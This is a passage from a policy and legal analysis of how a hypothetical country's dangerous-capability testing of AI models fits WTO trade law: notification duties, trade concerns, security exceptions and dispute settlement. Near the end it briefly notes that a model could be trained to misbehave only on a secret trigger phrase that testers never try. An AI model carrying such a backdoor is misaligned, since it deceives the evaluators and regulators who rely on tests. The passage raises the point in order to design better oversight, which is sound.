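The TBT Agreement required A to show its draft to other governments, which would probably have pointed out most of these problems before the rule became law. A instead published a finished rule and gave developers 30 days to comply.

### What A has to publish, and when

The duty to notify applies to drafts that may significantly affect trade and don't follow an international standard. A's rule meets both conditions, since it could keep foreign models off the market and no international standard covers the central part of its test. Article 2.9 applies to the limit on what models may be able to do, and Article 5.6, which is worded almost identically, applies to the test. A can cite both in one notification.

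A then has four things to do:

1. Publish a notice early enough for companies to find out about the plan.
2. Tell other Members, through the WTO Secretariat, which products the draft covers and what it is for, while A can still change it.
3. Send the draft to any Member that asks, and where possible point out where it departs from international standards.
4. Give all Members reasonable time to comment in writing, discuss the comments if asked, and take them into account.

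The Agreement doesn't define "reasonable time", but the TBT Committee recommends at least 60 days and encourages governments to allow 90. A government must consider comments but doesn't have to agree with them. If Brazil objected to the threshold of 10^26 operations, A could still keep it. A written reply would be the easiest way for A to prove that it had considered the objection first.

Governments use the notification form to state which products the draft covers, usually by giving a code. Azevedo found that the EU listed its AI Act under "information technology" in a classification of standards, while Kenya put a code of practice for AI under the customs heading for electrical machinery. Azevedo infers that governments notify without first deciding whether AI is a good or a service, and A doesn't have to decide either.

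Since 2016, a free website called ePing has sent daily or weekly alerts about new notifications to anyone who signs up. A developer could therefore learn of A's draft within days and ask its own government to respond.

#### Emergencies

Article 2.10 lets a government skip these steps when an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security arises or threatens to arise. The government must still notify the measure as soon as it is adopted, explain the urgent problem and accept comments. Article 5.7 sets the same rules for assessment procedures.

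Suppose A's testers discover that a model due for release next week can guide a novice through culturing a dangerous virus. A could block that model at once and notify the WTO of the order afterwards. A would have more trouble using the emergency route for its general rule, especially if its parliament had spent a year debating the bill.

#### The usual six months

Article 2.12 requires a reasonable interval between publishing a regulation and applying it, so that foreign producers can adapt. In 2001 the WTO's trade ministers decided that this normally means at least six months, unless waiting that long would make the regulation ineffective.

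The United States lost on this point in the clove cigarette case, where its ban took effect three months after President Obama signed it in June 2009. The Appellate Body treated the ministers' decision as an agreement on what "reasonable interval" means, and the United States hadn't shown that waiting six months would have defeated the ban's purpose. The panel had also found that the United States should have notified the draft. The ministers' decision mentions only Article 2.12, but Article 5.9 also requires a reasonable interval for assessment procedures, and developers need at least as long to prepare for a test.

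A's 30 days are much worse than the three months in the cigarette case, because A's test takes 90 days. A developer that submitted its model for testing on the day A published the rule would have to leave the market for 60 days, even if the laboratory started immediately.

A could argue that waiting six months would make its rule ineffective. The argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, since a developer could release one during the wait and nobody could then recall the downloaded copies. It is weaker for a hosted model, because A could order the developer to withdraw it once the rule applied.

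### How a specific trade concern works

The treaty doesn't mention specific trade concerns. Governments developed the practice from Article 13.1, which sets up the TBT Committee as a place to consult each other. Holzer (2018), in *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes*, traces the practice to June 1980, when the United States complained that new British health rules gave domestic poultry plants two years to adapt and American plants none.

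A concern usually starts when an exporter tells its government about a foreign draft. Officials then send comments or questions to the other country's enquiry point. If the answer doesn't satisfy them and they want to raise the matter at the next Committee meeting, they tell the Secretariat and the other government at least two weeks before it. Delegates often meet privately just before the Committee does, and some complaints end there. At the Committee meeting, the two sides read out prepared statements, and other governments can join in. Holzer found that a complaint from several governments puts more pressure on the regulator and is more likely to get results.

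Governments can raise a concern about a draft, a law already in force, or a measure that was never notified. In 2017, 56% of new concerns were about measures that had not been notified. If A doesn't notify its draft, other governments can still raise it in the Committee, and they would also complain about the missing notification.

Holzer reproduces the WTO's count of the issues governments raised in their concerns up to 2016. Governments asked for information or clarification 351 times, alleged an unnecessary barrier 315 times and complained about transparency 286 times. They raised international standards 204 times, discrimination 157 times and too little time to adapt 124 times. A single concern can include several of these issues. A's original rule could attract all six.

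#### Why governments rarely go further

In 2025 Members submitted 5,206 notifications and raised 40 new concerns, fewer than one per hundred notifications. The Committee's agenda is much longer than the number of new concerns suggests, because old ones stay on it. The Committee discussed 79 concerns at its November 2026 meeting, according to the WTO. Between 1995 and 2005 it typically discussed 10 to 15 at a meeting.

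Few of these concerns become formal disputes. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements* (Lachmann, 2025) counts 886 concerns since 1995 but only 57 disputes involving the Agreement, of which 11 led to findings under it. All 11 were also raised as concerns in the Committee, in one case after the dispute had begun.

One reason is that raising a concern takes less work than litigating. A concern requires a few pages of text and a delegate already in Geneva, whereas the average WTO dispute involved 28 measures and 180 claims, according to Holzer's figures. Litigation has also become less attractive since the Appellate Body stopped working, because a government that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing.

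Another reason, Lachmann suggests, is that a government may not want a ruling against a foreign measure if it might want a similar one itself. This matters for AI because the countries best placed to challenge A's test are those with large AI developers, and some of them also have state institutes that test models. These governments might prefer to complain about A's 30 days and its copied weights without asking a panel to decide how much testing a government may require.

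Poorer countries use the procedure much less. By the end of 2017, 73 Members had never raised a concern. Many lack the technical staff to read foreign drafts, or export too little to make raising concerns worthwhile.

### The AI Act in the Committee

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU notified the draft on 11 November as G/TBT/N/EU/850. The notification covered AI systems whether or not they were part of a physical product. It listed the objectives as consumer protection, health and safety, quality requirements and harmonization, and described the rules as "the minimum necessary requirements" for dealing with the risks.

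China raised a concern about the draft (number 736 in the WTO's database) in March 2022, and raised it again in July and November and in 2023. It made eight points at first. Among other things, it wanted a narrower definition of AI, objected to the requirement for error-free data, and asked the EU to delete the authorities' right to see source code. Later it questioned the assessment procedures and whether the penalties were proportionate.

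The EU defended its draft, as Azevedo reports from the Committee's minutes. It said its definition of AI was based on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and was as technology-neutral as possible, so that it would still work as AI changed. It also said that authorities would see source code only after giving reasons, and only when they needed it to check a high-risk system, and that providers would follow the assessment procedures in the relevant product laws. It said the penalties were modelled on those in its data protection law, although the draft's highest fine was 6% of turnover, compared with 4% under that law.

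The EU apparently never argued that AI was a service and therefore outside the Committee's authority. South Korea had made a similar argument in 2003 about a standard for mobile internet software. Lachmann finds that governments answering recent digital complaints no longer raise this objection, so it remains open how a panel would classify AI.

#### What changed between the draft and the law

| Subject | Draft of 2021 | Law of 2024 |
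|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software made with any technique on a list that included machine learning, logic-based and statistical methods | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs; no list |
| Data for high-risk systems | "Free of errors and complete" | The same, but only "to the best extent possible" |
| Authorities' access to source code | On a reasoned request, if necessary to check compliance | The same, but only if other tests and checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
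| Assessment of most listed uses, such as hiring | By the provider | By the provider |
| Highest fine for banned practices | 6% of turnover or €30 million | 7% or €35 million |
| Highest fine for breaking the data rules | 6% or €30 million | 3% or €15 million |

China got some of what it wanted on data, source code and most fines, but nothing on self-assessment or the fines for banned practices. Lachmann considers the new definition still broad and hardly a response to China. That judgement relies on a commentary about an intermediate text. The final law went somewhat further by dropping the list, and a recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

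The changes have better explanations than China's complaint, although the timing fits. European companies had also objected that no large dataset is free of errors. The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023, while the EU's legislators were negotiating the final text, and the law's wording closely follows the revision. Lachmann found that the EU used its replies to explain the draft, not to take in suggestions.

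There is better evidence of trade pressure on the source-code rule from inside the European Commission. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reports that the law professor Kristina Irion obtained internal papers in which the Commission's trade department made several requests about the draft Act. The papers indicate that the Commission restricted authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code because of a digital trade agreement. So a treaty the EU had already accepted probably did more to narrow the rule than China did in the TBT Committee.

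If that is right, the Committee will never see much of trade law's influence on AI tests, because officials will have narrowed the rules before notifying them. More such treaties are coming. The EU–India trade agreement, whose text the two sides released in February 2026, contains a broad ban on requiring access to source code. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* warns that the agreement's exceptions may not let Indian regulators audit algorithms before something goes wrong. Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) makes a good case for waiting, since nobody yet knows how much developers will have to disclose for an effective audit.

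#### The part nobody could comment on

The notified 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The EU's legislators added one during the negotiations, after ChatGPT came out. So governments that read the draft couldn't comment on the duty to evaluate the most capable models, which is the part of the Act closest to A's rule.

The Committee recommends that governments file a revised notification if they substantially rewrite a draft, but when to do so is still partly unsettled. In October 2025 Members were discussing which form to use as a measure changes, according to the WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025).

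Detailed rules can also go well beyond the original law. In March 2026, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models under draft* (Bertuzzi 2026) described draft procedural rules that would let the Commission inspect the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure of general-purpose models. A foreign government could raise a new concern about such rules even if it said nothing about the Act in 2021.

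### How many digital rules reach the Committee

Azevedo estimated that by July 2024 Members had notified around 500 measures on digital products and raised 51 concerns about such products. Azevedo searched the WTO's database for words such as "software", "robot", "sensor" and "AI", sorted the 3,676 results by hand, and warns of possible mistakes. The 500 include rules on drones, 5G equipment, self-driving vehicles and medical software, so the figure doesn't measure how many tests of AI models governments have notified.

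Azevedo also concludes that about 10% of the notifications led to further discussion. This doesn't follow, because so many concerns are about measures that nobody notified.

Lachmann used stricter criteria and found 47 digital concerns by summer 2025, more than half of them raised since 2020. All but one involved China, the EU or the United States. The count leaves out complaints only about the assessment procedure, such as where the laboratories are. That makes sense for a study of digital products, but it means neither total is a good guide to how often governments complain about tests like A's.

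Besides the EU's AI Act and Kenya's code, governments have notified many security rules for connected devices, including a Japanese assessment scheme, a voluntary American label and mandatory British requirements. AI laws that governments should have notified but didn't are much harder to identify, because the database contains only what governments submit and some laws fall outside the duty to notify. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for instance, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It sets no limit that a model must meet, so it probably isn't a technical regulation.

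### India's security tests for telecom equipment

India's experience is the closest precedent for A, because its rules also made foreign suppliers submit technology for security testing. India tightened its telecom equipment rules in 2009 and 2010, and they came to require security testing in Indian laboratories. Other governments raised a concern about the rules 30 times between November 2010 and May 2020. India repeatedly postponed the measures to implement them, and Lachmann thinks the complaints may have contributed to the delays. By the last discussion, the EU and Canada were mainly asking for clarification.

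India has since introduced another scheme, which requires manufacturers to have telecom equipment tested and certified. The United States complained first and China joined in, an unusual pairing in this field. When India extended the scheme to more equipment, China raised a separate concern, objecting only to the location of the testing facilities.

A can expect the same objection to its own laboratory requirement. Ten years of complaints in the Committee didn't stop India from requiring tests, but they may have given exporters years of extra time. For an AI developer that replaces its models every few months, a delay of even one year could be worth more than a change in the test.

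### How often a complaint changes anything

Nobody knows how often a concern leads a government to change its rule. Studies by people close to the system are encouraging. In *The role of WTO committees through the lens of specific trade concerns*, Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini (2020) examined 555 concerns from 1995 to 2018 and concluded that they help governments settle problems without litigation and bring out information that notifications don't contain. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) says trading partners address most concerns. Holzer found that most disappear from the agenda without becoming disputes.

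A concern can disappear because the regulator gave way, the complainant gave up, or exporters adapted. Some researchers count a concern as resolved if nobody has raised it for two years and there is no dispute. Lachmann gives examples of how this method can fail. The United States dropped a complaint about EU rules for radio equipment in November 2022, saying that the EU had ignored its comments. In March 2025, China revived a complaint about India's testing scheme that it had not raised since 2021.

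Official records, by contrast, understate how many concerns are resolved. Of the 886 concerns raised in the TBT Committee, governments have recorded 12 as resolved and 13 as partly resolved, under 3% in total. China told the Committee in 2020 that it had abandoned a set of rules on insurers' computer systems, yet the concern about those rules isn't among the 25. In the WTO's committee on food safety and animal and plant health, governments have recorded 56% of concerns as at least partly resolved. The gap is too large to be explained by better diplomacy alone, and differences in record-keeping probably account for much of it.

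In 2025 the WTO's goods council invited Members to say which of the old trade concerns raised there had been resolved, and they reported full or partial resolution for close to half. The Committee on Market Access adopted a similar procedure in March 2026, according to Global Trade Magazine's *WTO Adopts New Procedure for Tracking Resolved Trade Concerns* (2026). The TBT Committee would learn a lot by doing the same. At its November 2026 meeting, it heard of progress on three earlier concerns, including one about Indonesia's halal law.

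A complaint is least likely to change a measure that the regulator considers politically important. Between 2017 and November 2025, governments raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times, and both sides largely repeated themselves. Lachmann puts the AI Act in the same category. A study Lachmann cites on the EU's chemicals law found that complaints contributed at most to amendments on secondary and technical points.

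Secondary changes can still be valuable. Foreign governments probably won't talk A out of testing for biological-weapons capability, but they have a fair chance of getting a later start date, a clearer definition or a way to submit foreign results.

### The Committee's sessions on AI

The Committee also holds sessions where governments can discuss a technology without accusing anyone. In June 2023 it held one on AI and other intangible digital products and another on cybersecurity. A session in November 2025 covered standards for AI and machine learning, semiconductors and satellite navigation. A year later, speakers at the session on data standards discussed how accreditation and reliable measurement can make digital information trustworthy enough to lower testing costs.

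These sessions don't produce binding rules. They are useful to A because its testers could explain how they elicit a model's best performance, and hear why foreign laboratories do it differently, before any government has a law to defend.

The TBT Committee deals with goods, so some digital complaints go to the services council instead. According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, China complained there in June 2026 about the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act. In 2024 the TBT Committee agreed to hold joint sessions with other WTO bodies, and in November 2026 it held one with the committee on customs procedures. A joint session with the services council would be more useful for AI.

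### A new calendar for Country A

The Committee meets about three times a year. If A leaves 150 days between notifying its draft and publishing the final rule, other governments will have at least one meeting where they can raise concerns.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A publishes a notice and notifies the draft rule and test |
| 90 | Written comments close |
| By about 135 | The Committee meets, and A answers any concerns |
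| 150 | A publishes the final rule and its replies to comments |
| 330 | The rule takes effect |

The laboratory should start accepting models on day 150. With four teams and a 90-day test, it can finish eight models in the 180 days before the rule takes effect. If 24 models are already on sale, the other 16 will have no result on day 330, through no fault of their developers. A should let those stay on the market until their turn comes, provided the developers applied on time and a short screening test finds nothing alarming. The EU was more generous, giving providers of existing general-purpose models two years.

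AI changes quickly enough that a dangerous model could appear in the eleven months before the rule applies. If one does, A can use the emergency procedure for it. A should also notify a revised draft if the comments persuade it to change the threshold or the test substantially, even though this would require another round of comments.

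## Invoking national security

Country A can also defend its test on national security grounds if the test checks whether an AI model would help someone with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Under the TBT Agreement, national security is a legitimate reason to regulate, but the agreement still limits how A does so. The agreements on goods (GATT) and services (GATS) contain security exceptions that can excuse a breach altogether.

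### Security within the TBT Agreement

National security is the first legitimate objective listed in Article 2.2. Governments can also invoke it to depart from international guidance on testing under Article 5.4, and to adopt urgent measures without prior notice under Articles 2.10 and 5.7. A panel is unlikely to doubt that preventing biological attacks qualifies.

But A's rule still can't restrict trade more than necessary, so the case for testing over a secure connection is as strong as before. A security objective doesn't excuse discrimination either.

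A has more freedom to withhold information. Under Article 10.8.3, a Member doesn't have to provide information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A can therefore leave its test questions about pathogens out of its notification and its replies to other governments. Withholding them from a panel is riskier, because A may need them to show that a rival test misses dangerous models. It could ask the panel for special confidentiality procedures, which panels already adopt for business secrets.

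### What the exceptions say

Article XXI of GATT lets a Member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", if the action

- relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or their raw materials;
- relates to trade in arms, or in other goods meant to supply a military establishment; or
- is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

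Article XXI also lets Members withhold security information and carry out their obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace. GATS has a very similar exception, Article XIV *bis*.

Governments disagree about how much the phrase "which it considers" covers. The phrase clearly lets a Member judge whether its action is necessary. The United States maintains that the phrase also lets the Member decide whether there is an emergency, which would leave a panel with nothing to review.

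### Russia–Traffic in Transit

In 2016 Russia stopped lorries and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic from entering Russia directly from Ukraine. They had to go through Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some goods from transit. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party in the case, argued that no tribunal could decide such a matter.

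In 2019 the WTO panel rejected both arguments, holding that a tribunal can establish as fact whether a war or an emergency exists. It found support in the 1947 negotiations. A Dutch delegate had worried that a country might treat the unsigned peace treaties as an emergency and use them to justify building up its agriculture. The American delegate replied that an exception for anything related to security "would permit anything under the sun", so the drafters had tried to strike a balance. Internal papers show that the US delegation had argued over whether each country should interpret the exception for itself, and that those who wanted some outside review won the vote.

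The United States can find some support in the record. The same American delegate said that nobody could challenge an action under the exception as a violation, though a country harmed by it could still seek redress. But the remark leaves open who decides whether an action falls under the exception.

The panel divided the decisions between itself and the government as follows.

| Question | Who decides | What the panel looked for |
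|---|---|---|
| Is there an emergency in international relations? | The panel | Armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state |
| Did the government act during it? | The panel | The dates |
| Which essential security interests are at stake? | The government, in good faith | A sufficiently clear account, with more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict |
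| Could the measure protect them? | The panel | Only that the link isn't implausible |
| Is the measure necessary? | The government | Nothing further |

Political and economic disagreements don't amount to an emergency unless they also involve defence, military or public order interests. Russia won because the UN General Assembly had recognized the situation as involving armed conflict and other countries had imposed sanctions. Russia was guarded about the emergency, describing it to the panel as a "hypothetical question", but the panel called Russia's account of its security interests "minimally satisfactory" in the circumstances. A government relying on a less obvious emergency would have to explain much more.

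### Steel, and labels from Hong Kong

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that a worldwide glut was weakening industries that its defence depended on. In December 2022, panels ruling on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey found that an emergency in international relations had to be comparable in gravity to a war, and that the glut didn't qualify.

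Later that month another panel ruled on a US labelling requirement. After China tightened its control over Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required goods made there to be labelled "China". The WTO's *United States* (2022) accepted that events in Hong Kong had caused international tension, but looked for a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations and found none. The two sides still cooperated in several areas, trade continued largely as before, and US tariffs on Hong Kong's goods stayed the same.

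The panel contrasted this with a 2020 case in which Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar. The Saudi case also shows that a government can lose even in a real emergency. The panel there accepted measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but it saw no plausible link between the crisis and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate television service.

The United States refused to remove the label and said it would not cede decisions on essential security to the WTO, as The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022) reported. It appealed the steel and label rulings to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals. The *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2022), from the US trade representative's office (USTR), argues that WTO Members never agreed to legal review of essential security actions. USTR's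 *U.S. Second Written Submission* (2021) also argues that the internal papers from 1947 weren't a proper aid to interpretation.

*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, argues that the text doesn't support the US position. The strongest evidence against that position is the list of circumstances. If each government could decide for itself whether a circumstance existed, the list wouldn't limit any government willing to claim one. The American delegate in 1947 wanted protection against governments acting in bad faith, so it wouldn't be enough for the United States to reply that the list could still guide those acting in good faith.

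### Does the goods exception reach the TBT Agreement?

Article XXI of GATT begins with the words "Nothing in this Agreement", and the TBT Agreement is a separate treaty with no general security exception of its own. Hong Kong therefore argued that Article XXI couldn't excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement, while the United States argued that it could. The panel didn't decide the question because it had already found that the labels breached GATT and saw no need to rule on the TBT claim.

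The best argument for the US side is that the treaties should be read consistently with each other. It would be odd if GATT allowed a wartime measure and the TBT Agreement prohibited it. The TBT Agreement's preamble also recognizes that no country should be prevented from taking measures necessary for its essential security.

However, a preamble helps tribunals interpret duties but doesn't usually create exceptions to them. This preamble also leaves out the words "which it considers". The negotiators named security in particular articles of the TBT Agreement, which would have been largely unnecessary if Article XXI already covered the whole agreement. In disputes over China's exports of raw materials, the Appellate Body refused to apply GATT's general exceptions to a duty outside GATT that had no textual link to them. A government should assume that Article XXI doesn't cover breaches of the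 TBT Agreement.

The question has rarely come up because most security measures are embargoes, tariffs or export controls, which, unlike A's rule, don't lay down product characteristics. If A had breached a commitment under GATS, it could certainly invoke Article XIV *bis*. So A's right to a security exception is clearest for hosted models, where it also has the fewest duties.

### Is fear of AI misuse an emergency?

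If a panel did let A invoke Article XXI, A could easily identify an essential security interest, because the panel in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* defined the term to include protecting a country's people from external threats. One obvious example is a biological attack. A would find it harder to show that one of the circumstances listed in the article existed.

To decide whether there was an emergency in international relations, the panels looked for a crisis that had already damaged relations between countries, or for serious instability. A general fear that somebody might misuse a model doesn't qualify, because that danger, though it may be grave, can exist while A is on good terms with every other government. An expert forecast of a 5% chance of an engineered epidemic within ten years could justify a strict test under Article 2.2, but it wouldn't show that such an emergency existed.

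The answer would change if hackers working for Country B used AI models to shut down Country A's power grid and the two countries broke off relations. A could then block models from B immediately. It could also defend testing models from every country, since the attackers might switch to a model from elsewhere. A panel would ask only whether these measures could plausibly protect A, and would let A decide whether they were necessary.

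The other circumstances would help A less. A chatbot on general sale isn't a fissionable material, even if it can explain how to enrich uranium. A could argue that questions about enrichment "relate to" such materials, but the panel in the transit case read similar words as requiring a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its aim. That argument might cover the nuclear part of A's test, but not the biology or cyberattack parts. The exception for arms and military supplies would cover models sold to an army. To use it for ordinary models, A would have to persuade a panel that any product with a dangerous use is an implement of war, a definition that would also include trucks and fertilizer.

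A could also invoke the exception for obligations under the UN Charter. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the UN Security Council required all states to prohibit terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to control related materials. A could argue that its test helps carry out this duty. This is a better argument than claiming a permanent emergency. However, the resolution doesn't mention AI or require governments to test models, and no panel has ruled on such a claim.

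### Testing the product or the supplier's country

A's rule is based on what a model can do. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's Cybersecurity Act with a law under which a supplier's origin would also matter. The Commission could designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, and companies based in those countries, or controlled from them, would generally become "high-risk suppliers".

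High-risk suppliers would be unable to get EU cybersecurity certificates, and the Commission could ban their components from important systems, according to *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. Mobile networks would have at most 36 months to remove those components from key functions. A supplier could ask for an exemption, but only with clear evidence that the designated country couldn't exert undue influence over it.

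The Commission would judge countries by "non-technical risks". According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026), one factor is whether a country makes companies report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Others are a lack of effective courts and democratic controls, and hacking groups operating from the country. China is an obvious candidate because it has required companies since 2021 to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days.

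China objected at the WTO in May 2026. Feng's *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026) reports that China called the criteria arbitrary and said the EU hadn't justified using the security exception. China also accused the EU of breaching its duties not to discriminate between foreign countries or against foreign firms. In the services council in June, China added that the EU had promised to open its markets for data processing and computer repair, Kanth reports. The proposal would restrict high-risk suppliers in both markets, and would also restrict transfers of key data to designated countries. At the end of July, China's trade promotion agency asked for technology-neutral rules without country-specific provisions, according to CTILS's *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026).

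A study by KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU estimated that replacing Chinese suppliers would cost €367.8 billion over five years. The chamber represents companies that would lose business, so it has reason to favour a high figure. But even a fraction of that sum would make the proposal far more expensive than most tests.

#### The EU's reasons

The European Commission argues in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure have become more common and more sophisticated. It says that differing national rules leave some EU countries more exposed, and that an attack on one can spread to others. It promises to gather evidence about which assets are critical and to assess the economic effects before restricting suppliers.

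Solar inverters, which convert a panel's output for the grid, show why testing a product may not be enough. PV Tech's *EU's revised cybersecurity law targets 'high risk' suppliers* notes that Huawei has been a leading supplier and that many inverters connect to cloud servers. Even if a laboratory finds an inverter safe, its test cannot rule out that the maker will later change the software, perhaps on a government's orders.

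This is a good reason to ask who controls a supplier, but a weaker reason to presume that every company from a country is dangerous. CMS warns that the proposal could replace "component safety" with "country safety". In a case about Huawei equipment in Estonia, an adviser to the EU's highest court wrote in March 2026 that general suspicion isn't enough, and that authorities must look at what the equipment does, where it is in the network and how important it is there. Her opinion concerns EU law and doesn't bind the court, but it resembles the ruling in the railway dispute, where evidence about Ukraine in general couldn't show that particular factories were unsafe.

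#### How WTO law treats the difference

A Chinese model that passes A's test can go on sale, but under the EU proposal, a Chinese router could be excluded from a network even if nobody had found a flaw in it. An identical router from an undesignated country could stay. This openly discriminates by country, so the EU would probably need an exception.

The TBT Agreement may not apply. In *Seal Products* the Appellate Body found no basis for treating the hunter's identity as a characteristic of the product, and the nationality of a router's owner doesn't seem to be one either. China would then rely mainly on GATT and GATS. The EU could invoke the security exceptions in those agreements but would have to show an emergency. It could cite the war in Ukraine for Russian suppliers, but the 2022 rulings make an emergency much harder to show for Chinese suppliers, because the EU and China still trade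 heavily and maintain normal diplomatic relations.

A has some of the same worries as the EU. Developers can replace a hosted model after the test, and a model may have been trained to misbehave only when given a secret phrase that the testers never try. A can deal with this without naming countries. It could require every developer to say who can change the model and whether a government can order changes, and then check that customers are getting the version that passed. Developers that couldn't give satisfactory answers would face more checks, wherever they came from.

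### What the exception could save

In normal times, A doesn't need a security exception to require a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the TBT Agreement already allows a proportionate one. Without an emergency, A also can't use the exception to excuse the weaker parts of its rule, which are the copied weights, the single 90-day period, the laboratory requirement and the refusal to look at foreign results. Article 10.8.3 lets A keep the test questions secret whether or not there is an emergency.

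If Article XXI applies to TBT duties, A could justify much more in a real crisis with Country B. It could demand copies of model weights from B's developers, reject reports from B's laboratories and give no notice. Refusing a report from the British institute would be harder to link to a conflict with B, unless A had reason to think that B had tampered with the institute's work.

However, A could not defend its whole rule by waiting for a crisis, because it adopted the rule in peacetime. It would have to adopt new measures once the emergency began. No panel has said how soon such measures must end after relations recover. A should give them an expiry date and renew them only if the danger continues.

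## Bringing or defending a dispute, and what past rulings changed

Suppose A keeps its original rule and a foreign developer wants to challenge it. Only governments can bring cases, but Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets American firms petition their government, which may then start a case in Geneva. By 1985, 11 US cases had begun this way, according to *Review of the Effectiveness of Trade Dispute Settlement Under the GATT* (Tuthill, Guth and colleagues, 1985). The EU has a similar procedure.

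### The stages of a case

The complaining government first asks for consultations. If the two sides haven't settled after 60 days, it can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO Members, to set up a panel, usually of three people. The other side can block the request once. The United States did so on 24 November 2026, when Brazil asked for a panel on American import duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every Member, including Brazil, agrees to stop it.

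The WTO's timetable allows about a year from the request for consultations to a ruling, or 15 months with an appeal. Cases over product rules take longer. The sardine dispute took 19 months from the request for consultations to the adoption of the ruling, and the seal dispute took more than four and a half years.

The TBT Agreement also lets a panel appoint a group of technical experts. Citizens of the disputing countries can't join the group unless both sides agree, though the panel may make an exception if it can't find the expertise elsewhere. In a case between A and the United States over dangerous-capability evaluations, the panel might well need that exception, since many of the people who have run such tests are American.

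### What the winner gets

A government that loses must bring its measure into line with the rules, normally within 15 months. If it doesn't, the winner can seek compensation (usually lower tariffs on other goods) or permission to retaliate. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2012) describes both remedies as temporary. If the two sides disagree about whether the loser has complied, either can ask for another panel.

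Retaliation usually means higher tariffs on the loser's exports. An arbitrator can limit the value of the retaliation to the trade harm that continues after the deadline for compliance. The winner can't recover what its exporters lost before that deadline, and the exporters receive nothing.

Suppose A's 90-day wait costs a developer $9 million in sales per model, and the developer releases two models a year. If a ruling takes three and a half years and compliance another 15 months, the developer loses about $86 million, which it can't recover through any WTO procedure. By then, it will also have released nine newer models. So a case is worth bringing to help future models or deter other countries from copying A, but it will end too late to help the model that prompted it.

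The losing government also chooses how to comply with the ruling. A panel may suggest a method but can't require it. If A lost because it exempted an equally dangerous domestic model, it could comply by testing that model too. The foreign developers would still wait 90 days, but so would their domestic competitor.

### Appeals into the void

The Appellate Body has no members to hear appeals, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing. The ruling is never adopted, so the government has no duty to comply. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". By April 2025, governments had done this with 32 panel rulings, according to a WTO count cited in the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*.

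As Tuthill and colleagues describe, this has in effect restored the veto that losing governments had under GATT, where adopting a ruling required a consensus that included them.

In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 Members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused, and maintains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to. It has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. But the United States still appeals to the Appellate Body when it loses a case, even though the body has no members. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act, Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

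In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years. Members have been discussing whether to make panel reports final, but the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, ended its October 2026 meeting without agreeing on any reforms, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

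Panels still issue rulings, and governments sometimes accept defeat. Nobody appealed the two palm oil rulings, so the Dispute Settlement Body adopted both. Indonesia won one of them against the EU. In 2022, after losing to the EU over nickel ore exports, Indonesia had appealed to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) lists the cases from 2020 to 2022 in which governments gave up an appeal, appealed to the defunct body, or went to arbitration.

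IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels still treat the Appellate Body's old rulings as implicitly authoritative. A's lawyers should therefore expect a panel to start from the tuna and railway rulings, even though nobody can correct the panel if it misreads them.

### Who can bind whom

In 2020 a group of Members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). A participant that loses to another before a panel can appeal to arbitrators chosen at random from a pool of ten, whose decision is binding. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement grew to 62 Members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026).

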